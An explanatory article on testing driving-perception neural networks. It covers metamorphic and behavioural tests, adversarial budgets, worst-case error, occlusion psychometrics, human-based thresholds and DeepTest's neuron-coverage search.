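# Behavioural testing of deep neural networks for driving perception, and how it complements adversarial robustness evaluation

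## What behavioural tests check that accuracy and attacks do not

An automated driving system has to work out what surrounds the car before it can plan where to go. This task is called perception, and deep neural networks now do much of it. A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers from example images, so nobody writes the rules by hand. A perception network takes in camera pixels, or distance points from a laser scanner, and outputs a description of the scene. An object detector draws a box around each car or pedestrian and attaches a name and a confidence. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pavement. Some experimental networks skip the description and output a steering angle.

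Errors at this stage can spread to the rest of the car. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that misses a stop sign, after which the car may not stop. It also describes a harmless error, in which the network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different one, but both signs order a stop, so the car still behaves correctly. A wrong output from one network therefore does not always cause a *system-level failure*, which means wrong behaviour of the whole vehicle.

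Developers usually judge a perception network by its accuracy on images not used in training. Behavioural tests and adversarial evaluations supplement this measure. A *behavioural test* uses only the network's outputs to check whether it meets a stated expectation for a chosen situation or a chosen change to the input, such as fog or an added pedestrian. An *adversarial evaluation* searches for the most harmful change to the input within a set limit.

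### What an average leaves out

Developers measure held-out accuracy by setting aside some labelled images before training and later counting how many the network gets right. How well this estimates accuracy on the road depends on how closely those images resemble the roads the car will drive on. Engineers call the intended driving conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) the system's *operational design domain*, and a test set can cover it very unevenly.

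A test set might contain 1,000 images of pedestrians, 960 taken by day and 40 at night, with one pedestrian in each. If a detector misses 20 of the pedestrians at night and none by day, it finds 98% of them overall but only 50% at night. The overall score depends on the mix of images as well as on the detector. On a test set with equal numbers of day and night images, the same detector would score about 75%.

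Real detectors show the same pattern. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and then tested them in fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Their score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A box counts as right when it overlaps the true one by at least half. At night the score fell by 50 to 63%, depending on the detector, while in fog it fell by at most 3%. For YOLO11m, one of the stronger detectors, the average score over the four conditions was about three quarters of the clear-weather score, but the night score was less than half of it. The drop at night also varied by type of object, from 22% for cars to 35% for people and 91% for trucks.

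The training data contained no night scenes, so the experiment is weak evidence about detectors trained on them. The adverse-weather images come from a different dataset, so different streets and cameras could explain part of any loss. The score hardly changed on the fog images, which also come from that second dataset. This is some evidence against that explanation, although the fog scenes may have been easier. The night images contain only 22 trucks, so the 91% is not a dependable estimate, but it is a reason to collect more images of trucks at night.

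Averages also usually count every object equally, which is a weakness for driving. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a nearby object generally matters more for safety than a distant one, and they argue that average performance on a test set is not sufficient for safety-relevant uses. Splitting the test set helps if the split follows something that matters. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that the subsets now commonly used for pedestrian detection do not allow an evaluation suited to the application. The paper instead sorts detection errors by rule, using pixel-level outlines of the people and objects in each scene.

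All of this requires labelled images of the condition being tested. A developer who suspects that a network performs poorly on wet roads at dusk, for example, needs images of those conditions with the correct answer marked on each.

### Checking an output without knowing the right answer

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before neural networks were used for driving. A *test oracle* is a rule or source used to decide whether an output is right, and the lack of one is called the *test oracle problem*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way around it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). A tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. The rule that links the outputs is called a *metamorphic relation*.

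For example, suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits. Few people could say whether its answer for 1.234 is right in the ninetieth digit. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the program must give the same answer for 1.234 and π − 1.234, apart from rounding. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the true sine. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, the shortest route through a network of points. On a large network nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, swapping the start and the end must leave the distance unchanged.

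Passing a test of this kind is only weak evidence that a system is correct. A program that returned zero for every input would satisfy the sine relation. Similarly, a detector that misses a pedestrian in both the original photograph and a foggy copy would pass a test that only compares the two outputs.

The method suits driving because the oracle problem is severe there. *AutoMT* (2025) observes that real traffic is too complex for anyone to list the expected outcome of every scene, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as a major bottleneck. People have mostly written the relations by hand, but *AutoMT* uses language models to extract them from traffic rules and another software agent to check whether each relation applies to a given test case.

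Some relations expect the output to change. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) tests cars that pool their laser scans, and it uses one relation for inserting an object and another for deleting one. Write $D(s)$ for the set of objects that the system detects in a scene $s$, and $e$ for the object inserted or deleted. The two expectations are then roughly

$$D(s \text{ with } e) = D(s) \cup \{e\}, \qquad D(s \text{ without } e) = D(s) \setminus \{e\}.$$

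Because the tester added or removed $e$, they know what should differ without labelling the rest of the scene. This assumes that nothing else changes, which can be false. An inserted lorry may hide a cyclist, for example, and a detector that then stops reporting the cyclist is behaving correctly. Testers call a reported failure of this sort a *false alarm*. False alarms are a persistent problem for driving relations because these are expectations about roads and people, which are less certain than a theorem about sines.

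### Three types of behavioural test

Many later tests of neural networks follow a scheme from work on language. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) criticises held-out accuracy because held-out data often carries the same biases as the training data, and because a single number gives little help in finding where a model fails. In the paper's method, CheckList, the tester lists the abilities that a task needs, such as handling negation, and probes each with up to three types of test.

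A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers that test one ability. For programs that judge whether a text is favourable, one such set used sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The models BERT and RoBERTa had similar accuracy on a standard benchmark (92.7% and 94.8%), but BERT failed 84.8% of these sentences and RoBERTa only 7.2%. A driving version might show a single adult in the middle of an empty, sunlit road, in many kinds of clothing and posture, and require the detector to find the person every time.

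An *invariance test* makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. Replacing one place name with another in a message about an airline should not affect its sentiment, but it changed the classification by Google's commercial service in 20.8% of cases. In a driving test, the tester might take an original photograph, the *seed image*, and repaint a parked van from white to blue. The detector should still mark the pedestrian beside it. DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving networks, compared steering angles before and after such changes.

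In a *directional test*, the output should move in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame." to messages and counted a failure when the predicted sentiment became noticeably more positive. Google's service failed 34.6% of the time. For a network that proposes a speed, the tester could insert a pedestrian into the lane ahead and require that the speed not rise. The tester does not have to work out the correct speed first, because the test checks only the direction of the change.

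Invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations, so they can run on unlabelled data. Minimum functionality tests need labels, but these are easy to produce because the tester builds each case around a known answer. The method also seems to help people think of things to test. In one of the paper's user studies, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Failure rates on these tests are not error rates in use, because the tests can include many cases that are rare in practice, such as a thousand templated sentences of a kind customers seldom write or a thousand generated images of a fog that seldom forms.

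*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) applies the scheme to image classifiers, with operations that rotate, cover, blur or shuffle patches of a picture. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that retrieves images matching a user's written description. The user marks the images on which the model fails, and AdaVision retrieves more like them. Its users found that a commercial Google detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. Gao and colleagues count a group of images as a bug when its failure rate is far above the overall rate. The night images in the example above, at 50% against 2%, would easily qualify.

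### Adversarial examples and budgets

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by optimisation, to make the network get it wrong. The altered image should still look much like the original to a person. This similarity is hard to define, and Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that researchers have largely settled for a numerical substitute, which requires the two images to be within a small distance of each other, measured pixel by pixel.

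That distance is the *perturbation budget*. A colour image normally stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. Under an L-infinity budget of 8, an attack may change every value by up to 8. Under an L0 budget of 8, it may change up to eight pixels by any amount. Neither measure matches human judgement very closely. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees changes a great many pixel values but leaves it looking almost the same, so a small pixel budget excludes a change that a bump in the road could cause.

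Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack *white-box* when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box attacks make very strong assumptions about the attacker. NIST says researchers study them mainly to test a system against the worst case and to find out whether its defences hold.

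### Average and worst-case error

Three quantities make the comparison exact. Let $f$ be the network and $x$ an image with correct answer $y$, drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of road images. Let $C$ be a set of *natural changes*, meaning changes that can occur without an attacker, such as rain, glare or a tilted camera, restricted here to those that leave the correct answer as it was. $P_C$ states how often each change occurs. The average error over sampled natural changes is

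$$E_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P_C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) \neq y\big)\Big].$$

The worst-case error over the same natural changes is

$$E_{\text{natural}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\{f(c(x)) \neq y\}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so an image counts as an error if even one allowed change defeats the network. The worst-case error over a pixel budget $\varepsilon$ has the same form, with an added pattern $\delta$ in place of the natural change:

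$$E_{\text{pixel}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\Big].$$

*Worst-case robustness* is one minus either of the last two quantities. The average follows *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which states it as accuracy instead of error. The paper also gives a formula for the pixel case, but takes the worst case outside the probability. Read literally, that formula applies one pattern $\delta$ to every image. Attacks normally choose a new pattern for each image, so the maximum here is inside the expectation.

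Average and worst-case error can differ greatly. Suppose there are ten images and ten allowed tilts, and the network fails on each image at exactly one tilt. Ten of the hundred combinations fail, so the average error is 10%. But the network fails on every image at some tilt, so the worst-case error is 100%.

Engstrom and colleagues measured such a gap on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image, and changed only the way of picking among them. An ordinary network produced these error rates:

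| How they picked the rotation and shift | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 24% |
| One at random | 37% |
| Search that follows the network's gradients | 37% |
| Worst of ten at random | 52% |
| Worst on a grid of 775 combinations | 69% |

The lower four rows all use the same network and the same set of allowed changes. Because rotating an image cuts off its corners, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a black margin around each image to preserve the whole picture, and the error under the grid was even higher. The percentages do not carry over to driving, since few cars will ever film the road at a tilt of 30 degrees, but the ordering of the methods is useful.

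A gradient shows which small change to the input would increase the network's error fastest, and following it is the standard way to find harmful pixel patterns. For rotations and shifts, however, the gradient row shows hardly any improvement over a single random pick, because the error rises and falls irregularly with the angle and the search gets stuck on minor peaks. The gradient search found an error of 37%, when the worst-case error was at least 69%. Any worst-case error found by search is only a lower bound, because the search may have missed other failures.

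Each measure also depends on a choice the tester must make. The average depends on the frequencies in $P_C$. ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, covers 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and its summary score gives fog the same weight as motion blur or image compression. A car driven in a foggy valley would need different weights. The worst case doesn't depend on frequencies, but it does depend on which corruptions $C$ includes, and adding one thicker grade of fog may raise it sharply.

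### Which changes, and who picks them

Evaluations differ in which changes they allow and, separately, in how the evaluator chooses among them. The allowed changes may be *meaningful* ones, which a person could describe in terms of the scene or the camera, or *arbitrary* ones, which are any pattern of pixel values within a budget. The evaluator may choose among them by sampling at random, working through a fixed grid, or searching for failures.

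| | Sampled | Gridded | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful changes | one random rotation per image | the 775 rotations and shifts; the five strengths in ImageNet-C | worst of ten random rotations; AdaVision's hunt for failures |
| Arbitrary pixel changes | random noise within a budget | not feasible | attack within a pixel budget |

A grid search can't cover changes to individual pixel values because there are too many combinations. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 values, so trying only a small increase and a small decrease for each would take 2 to the power of 268,203 images. A grid does work for rotation and shift, because three numbers are enough to describe them.

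Plenty of work falls outside the upper left of this table, where people tend to place behavioural tests, and the lower right, where they tend to place adversarial evaluations. Du and colleagues include adversarial examples among the test types in their checklist. Physical attacks on traffic signs use stickers, which are ordinary objects, but a search chooses their pattern. Abrecht and colleagues treat weather, sensor noise and deliberate attacks as triggers of one underlying weakness, *brittleness*, in which the prediction changes greatly in response to an input change that doesn't alter the meaning of the scene. The boundary between the two rows is also blurry, because random noise on every pixel looks arbitrary but cameras produce something like it in poor light.

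Behavioural tests and adversarial attacks overlap in more than the changes they make to images. A pixel attack assumes that a change within the budget leaves the correct answer the same, which is an invariance relation. The attack is therefore an invariance test that finds its altered image by search. Even a white-box attack uses the network's internals only to find that image, and whether the network passes still depends on its output.

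Only invariance tests resemble adversarial attacks in this way. A standard pixel attack does not check whether the car would slow down if a pedestrian were added to the scene. A network that proposes the same moderate speed for every image would look perfectly stable under attack, because no change to the pixels can alter its output. It might even score well on average on a test set made up mostly of open road. But it would fail a directional test that requires the speed to fall when a child steps into the lane.

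## Testing a driving network as a psychologist tests a person

Driving examiners cannot see how a learner's brain works, so they judge the learner by watching them drive. In 2020 Utesch and colleagues proposed judging automated driving systems in a similar way. Software reviewers often check safety by reading source code, but a neural network's code describes only how the network learns, not how it will react.

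The proposal combines four methods. The first, taken from experimental psychology, is to present chosen situations to the system and build a model of how it responds. In *penetration testing*, which comes from computer security, testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour with as little effort as possible. In *shadowing*, a human drives while the system only records what it would have done, and testers compare the two. In *supervised driving*, the system drives in ordinary traffic while a person stands by to take over. Utesch and colleagues compare shadowing to the theory part of a driving test and supervised driving to the practical part. Experiments and penetration tests come first, and developers repeat them after each round of repairs until the system seems ready for traffic.

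### Building a model of a hidden process

Utesch and colleagues use memory research to explain the psychological method. People remember some of what happened last month and forget the rest, so a first model needs only a store that loses information. Hermann Ebbinghaus refined this model in the nineteenth century by learning nonsense syllables and recording how quickly he forgot them. He forgot most of them almost at once, but he could remember those that survived the first week for a long time. Other experimenters found that people who were briefly shown a row of items could repeat only about five to seven. But people remember twelve digits much better when they appear as four three-digit numbers, so the limit seems to apply to groups rather than single digits.

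A model built this way can predict results that nobody has yet observed. This one predicts, without any examination of the brain, that a password of five ordinary words (33 letters in all) is easier to remember than one of 12 random characters.

Utesch and colleagues suggest showing a driving system signs, lane markings, obstacles and other road users with different amounts hidden from view. Testers would then compare its braking or steering with the expected response. The proposal gives no further detail, but other work provides most of what a full test needs.

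### A worked test with partly hidden pedestrians

Existing labels for hidden pedestrians are too coarse for such a test. A pedestrian who is 60% hidden counts as heavily occluded in one common dataset, CityPersons, and as moderately occluded in another, EuroCity Persons. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) instead calculated the hidden share from the visible body parts. They sorted 820 pedestrians into ten levels, from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden, and ran seven detectors on them. Most detectors missed many more people once over half the body was hidden, but RetinaNet began to do so at about 30%.

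Those images show different people in different places. A tighter experiment would hide the same pedestrian by different amounts:

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Stimuli | 200 daylight scenes, each with one adult at the kerb 30 metres ahead |
| Levels | a van, hedge or signboard hides 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90% of the body |
| Control images | the same scenes and covers without the pedestrian |
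| Expected response | the detector marks the person; in a test of the whole car, the car slows |
| Score | the share of pedestrians found at each level, summarised by a fitted curve |

Only the occlusion changes within each scene, so distance, light and clothing cannot explain a drop in the score. The control images reveal detectors that succeed by marking almost everything. In the experiment by Gilroy and colleagues, the detectors SSD and SSDlite found the most pedestrians at high levels of occlusion, but also produced roughly 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN. In one image, only one of the 84 boxes SSD drew was correct.

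Psychologists summarise results like these with a *psychometric function*, a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the chance of a response. *IG-MCTS* (2025), a paper on human–robot navigation, gives a standard form:

$$P(x) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma-\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}.$$

In this test, $x$ is the visible share of the body and $P(x)$ is the chance that the detector marks a person there. The rate of false marks on the control images gives $\gamma$, and the rate of misses on fully visible pedestrians gives $\lambda$. The curve is halfway up at $x = \alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises.

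Suppose the fitted values are $\gamma = 0.02$, $\lambda = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 20$. The detector then finds 97% of pedestrians who are half hidden, 51% of those who are 70% hidden and 14% of those who are 80% hidden. The curve also predicts 73% for pedestrians who are 65% hidden, a level the tester never used. The tester can check this prediction with new images at that level. If the detector does much worse, the curve leaves out something that matters, perhaps which part of the body is hidden. Gilroy and colleagues examined one such factor by separating pedestrians with visible heads from the others. Detection generally worsened with occlusion in both groups, so hidden heads cannot fully explain the decline.

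*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fits such curves to both 19 people and several vision models, using pictures that blend a duck and a rabbit in five proportions.

### Why the proposal adds penetration testing

Experiments build knowledge in small steps and cover only the factors someone thought to vary. Even if a network's performance changes smoothly across ten levels of occlusion, one particular strip of tape on a sign may still defeat it. Penetration testers look for such failures directly. Utesch and colleagues argue that almost anything can happen in real traffic, so testers should push a system to its limits before it drives there. Weaknesses found this way also give experimenters something new to investigate.

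They suggest that testers use tools such as tape, water, mud and a torch, in varying positions and amounts. They also suggest sending the car false radio messages, changing how vehicles reflect radar, and disconnecting components.

The proposal treats all of these as attacks, although mud and glare are not usually the work of an attacker. The cause hardly matters when looking for weaknesses, because a network responds in the same way to the same pixels whatever produced them, but it matters a great deal when estimating risk. If mud causes a misreading in only one place on a sign, it will rarely land there by chance, but a vandal who knows the place can put it there every time. A tester using mud should therefore report the average error, the worst case and how hard the worst case was to find. Natural and hostile causes can also occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous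 Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a trial with an altered stop sign in severe fog and low light.

### What road testing adds, and what nobody has tried

Shadowing exposes a system to situations that no experimenter planned. Utesch and colleagues describe a driver who goes too fast, follows another car too closely and nearly hits it when it brakes. Researchers may find from the log that the system would have kept a safe distance, but they cannot tell what would have happened next, because a slower car would have met different traffic.

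Supervised driving lets the system's choices affect what happens next, but Utesch and colleagues cite an estimate that a system would need to drive about 6.62 billion kilometres to demonstrate its safety sufficiently. Even that distance would only represent the kinds of roads and situations it included. For example, a million kilometres of quiet motorway are weak evidence of how the system would handle a junction full of cyclists.

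The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments with the four methods. Utesch and colleagues say researchers still have to find out whether the methods work. They also point out that a software update can remove an ability as well as add one, so each result holds only for the version tested. Standard experiments would make retesting easier, but testers would still have to repeat them after an update.

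### Using people to set the limit

The occlusion test does not settle how much of a pedestrian may be hidden before a miss becomes excusable. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes basing such limits on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the network's answers either.

This requires a common scale for different changes to an image. Hu and colleagues used *visual information fidelity* (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information remains in the altered copy. They defined visual change as $\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$, so 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the picture, count as 0. Image editor settings are unsuitable as a scale because the same increase in brightness may reveal a car in a dark photograph but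 hide one in a pale photograph.

About 2,000 people then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, with 1,000 altered images for each kind and five people judging every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. They set one threshold for correct answers and another for giving the same answer as on the original. Five of the eight pairs were:

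| Change | Threshold for correct answers | Threshold for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The threshold for blur is probably so high partly because people only had to tell cars from everything else, which is an easy task. The thresholds also depend on the images. For frost, the threshold for correct answers fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. The number of participants matters too, because a larger experiment can detect a smaller drop in accuracy. A car maker would therefore have to run new trials with images from its own cameras.

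Call the two thresholds $t_c$ and $t_p$. Let $A$ be the network's accuracy, and let $S$ be the share of images on which it gives the same answer before and after the change. The two requirements are

$$A(\Delta_v \le t_c) \ge A(\text{originals}), \qquad S(\Delta_v \le t_p) \ge S(\Delta_v \le \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small amount of visual change. The second requirement is an invariance test with a measured limit.

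Both requirements are relative, so a poor network can pass. In an illustration in the paper, the classifier ResNet50 gets one image in three right both before and after a brightness change, which satisfies the first requirement. A developer would also need to set a minimum accuracy.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points when images were altered within the range that people tolerate. ResNet50 lost an estimated 0.45 points under noise and failed because the test could not rule out a drop. On CIFAR-10, the losses ranged from about 0.8 to 8 points. Accuracy alone can also miss a weakness. Under image compression, one network ranked second of seven for accuracy but last for consistency, which measures whether a network gives the same answer before and after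 the change.

A network that met these requirements could still be vulnerable to attack. An invisible pixel pattern has a $\Delta_v$ of 0, well inside the tolerated range, but the test averages over a sample of ordinary changes such as frost and blur. That sample would almost never include a pattern optimised to fool the network.

Driving networks usually have to locate objects as well as name them. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and Czarnecki, 2020) had already tried the idea on an object detector. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) split detection into finding an object and then classifying it, with a separate requirement for each step. Two models for detecting people had the same average precision, 0.39, but different strengths. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully each requirement was met, one model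 scored 0.77 for finding people and 0.84 for classifying them, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. A developer could use these scores to decide which step to improve.

### Comparing the whole range

A single threshold does not show how quickly a network gets worse on either side of it. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people and networks across the full range from no visual change to total loss, using 14 kinds of corruption, 16 object categories and 7,718 participants. Existing benchmarks leave gaps in this range. The motion-blur images in ImageNet-C cover only a third of it, while the new test images cover 97%.

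For each corruption, Shen and colleagues drew one accuracy curve for people and one for the network. Let $A_h$ and $A_m$ be the areas under the human and machine curves. Let $L_h$ be the area by which people lead and $L_m$ the area by which the network leads. The paper's two scores are

$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{L_h}{A_h}, \qquad \text{MRSI} = \frac{L_m}{A_m}.$$

HMRI, the human-relative index, is 1 only if the network never does worse than people. MRSI, the superiority index, is above 0 if the network does better than people at any noise level. Suppose the area for people is 0.80, and people lead by an area of 0.10 in light noise while the network leads by 0.05 in heavy noise. The network's area is then 0.75, HMRI is 0.875 and MRSI is about 0.07. Because the scores are separate, a network can't make up for mistakes in light noise by doing well in noise so heavy that hardly anyone can see.

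None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range of visual change, and the gap was largest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the best three were more accurate than people once visual change passed 0.85. People responded similarly to four kinds of noise, whereas most networks performed better with uniform than with Gaussian noise. Testers can therefore reuse human results across kinds of noise that have similar effects on people, but they still have to test the network on each kind.

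Training closes some of the gap. Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images, and its HMRI for glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The retraining used the same kinds of corruption as the test, so the gain is weak evidence of how the network would handle unfamiliar ones.

VIF, the visual-change scale, does not handle some changes that matter for driving, such as the geometric change from a tilted camera. It was designed for changes like blur and noise, so it is also a poor measure of the change when a van blocks the view of a pedestrian. The occlusion test above would need its own human trials, with the visible share of the pedestrian's body as the scale.

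For some perception tasks, such as estimating how every pixel moves between two video frames, people have no natural way to give an answer. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for such tasks, asked people which of three corruption strengths looked reasonable for a clean image. Their choices matched the benchmark's settings 87% of the time. This is evidence that the corrupted images are realistic, but it does not show how much corruption a network should tolerate.

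### Where the human standard fits

Roads and high-visibility clothing are designed for human eyes, so it is reasonable to expect a car to recognise what that clothing makes obvious to a driver. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes trials by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in which three cars with automatic emergency braking approached a dummy at 25 mph. Reflective strips on the limbs help drivers recognise a moving person quickly, yet the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all for a dummy wearing them. The human standard was attainable for a car already on sale, since the Subaru Forester stopped in every trial except one with the strips, in which it still cut its speed by more than 80%.

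In the same trials, when the dummy wore white, the CR-V cut its speed by 95% under weak crosswalk lighting but by only 62% under lighting twice as strong. A smooth curve that assumes better visibility always helps would have missed this weaker braking.

UN rules approved in June 2026 require automated systems to perform the whole driving task at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Matching people who see a photograph for a fifth of a second is a different standard, because a driver can keep looking, slow down and look again. A network may therefore meet limits based on a brief glance and still fail where a competent driver would not.

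Human limits can also be too lax because machines sometimes see better. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six artificial distortions, giving people 2.5 seconds per image. The best models beat the best person by a wide margin when stickers or shapes covered part of the object, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that broke the picture into bent vertical lines. These results look more favourable to machines than those of Shen and colleagues, but Li and colleagues took the best model for each distortion, while Shen and colleagues followed each network across the whole range. The models in *LAION-C* also made different mistakes from people, so equal accuracy would not guarantee that a network recognises the pedestrians any driver would notice.

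A limit based on human sight may be irrelevant for other sensors. Radar can detect vehicles through rain that is too heavy for cameras or human eyes, and a laser scanner supplies its own light at night. If a car with these sensors hits a pedestrian in dark clothing, the fact that a human driver would not have seen the pedestrian either is a poor excuse. A limit based on stopping distance would suit these sensors better. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it has to detect the pedestrian at least that far away. If fog prevents every sensor from doing so, the car should slow down, because it needs only about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h.

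## How DeepTest checks steering under altered camera images

DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) alters pictures from a car's front camera, for example by tilting them or adding fog, and checks whether a steering network still steers roughly as a human driver did. An object detector either marks a pedestrian or misses them, but a steering angle can be slightly wrong without doing harm, so anyone testing a steering network has to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

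### Three networks and nine changes

Udacity, an online school, ran a public contest to predict a human driver's steering angle from camera images. Tian and colleagues tested three of the entries, Rambo (second place), Chauffeur (third) and Epoch (sixth). Rambo merges three networks and uses the differences between consecutive frames. Chauffeur passes features of the latest 100 frames to a second network with a memory. Epoch uses a single network that processes one frame at a time. None of the three controls the brakes or the accelerator, so the tests cover only steering.

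DeepTest can make nine changes to a seed image. Seven are simple operations on the pixels:

| Change | What DeepTest does | Range of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | adds a constant to every pixel value | 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value | 1.2 to 3 times |
| Translation | shifts the picture diagonally | 10 to 100 pixels each way |
| Scaling | enlarges the picture | 1.5 to 6 times |
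| Shear | slants the picture sideways | factors of 0.1 to 1 |
| Rotation | turns the picture | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Blur | mixes neighbouring pixels | ten filter settings |

The other two, fog and rain, come from combinations of Adobe Photoshop filters. Later tools generate more realistic weather and whole new scenes.

Weak versions of these changes make reasonable invariance tests, because a slight tilt or a duller sky does not change where the road goes. The strongest versions, such as a 30-degree tilt or multiplying pixel values by 3, are harder to justify as invariance tests. The multiplication sets every value above 85 to the maximum of 255, so the brighter parts of the scene become plain white.

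### Neuron coverage

DeepTest can make 70 altered versions of each image by applying one of seven changes at one of ten strengths. Applying two changes in a row gives 4,900 versions, and applying three gives 343,000, so Tian and colleagues used *neuron coverage* to choose among them.

The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers record what share of a program's lines their tests run. A line that no test runs may hide a fault. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any image runs the same lines of code and the behaviour depends on the learned numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017), a tool that looks for inputs on which several networks disagree, therefore counted neurons instead of lines. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network, and each produces an output of its own for every image. For a test set $T$ and a network with neurons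 $N$,

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

Here $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for image $x$, rescaled relative to the rest of its layer, and $t$ is a threshold, which Tian and colleagues set to 0.2. Suppose a layer has five neurons, and one image gives outputs of 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, while another gives 0.1, 0.4, 1, 0 and 0.1. Together the two images push the first three neurons above 0.2, so coverage is 60%. With a threshold of 0.5, it would be 40%.

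The threshold matters even more on real networks, and a coverage figure means little without it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that coverage of a steering network called DAVE2 was 78% at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2 and below 1% at 0.75.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the network steered correctly. Two images that activate the same neurons have the same coverage, even if the network steers off the road on one of them. DeepTest uses the network's internals only to choose images, and it checks only the steering angle to decide whether the network passed.

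### The greedy search

The search starts with a stack of seed images and repeats these steps:

1. Take the image on top of the stack.
2. Pick two changes and a random strength for each. If earlier changes raised coverage, reuse one of them.
3. Apply the changes and run the network on the result.
4. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image activated, keep it and put it on the stack, so that later rounds alter it further.
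5. Otherwise discard it and try again. After a set number of failed tries, move on to the next image.

The search is *greedy* because it keeps any immediate gain in coverage and never checks whether another choice would have led further. Starting from 100 seed images, it reached higher coverage than single changes did, and with far fewer pictures:

| Network | Seed images only | 7,000 images with single changes | Greedy search |
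|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image part) | 46% | 75% | 88%, with 254 images |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51%, with 221 images |
| Rambo (second of its three networks) | 30% | 58% | 70%, with 864 images for all of Rambo |

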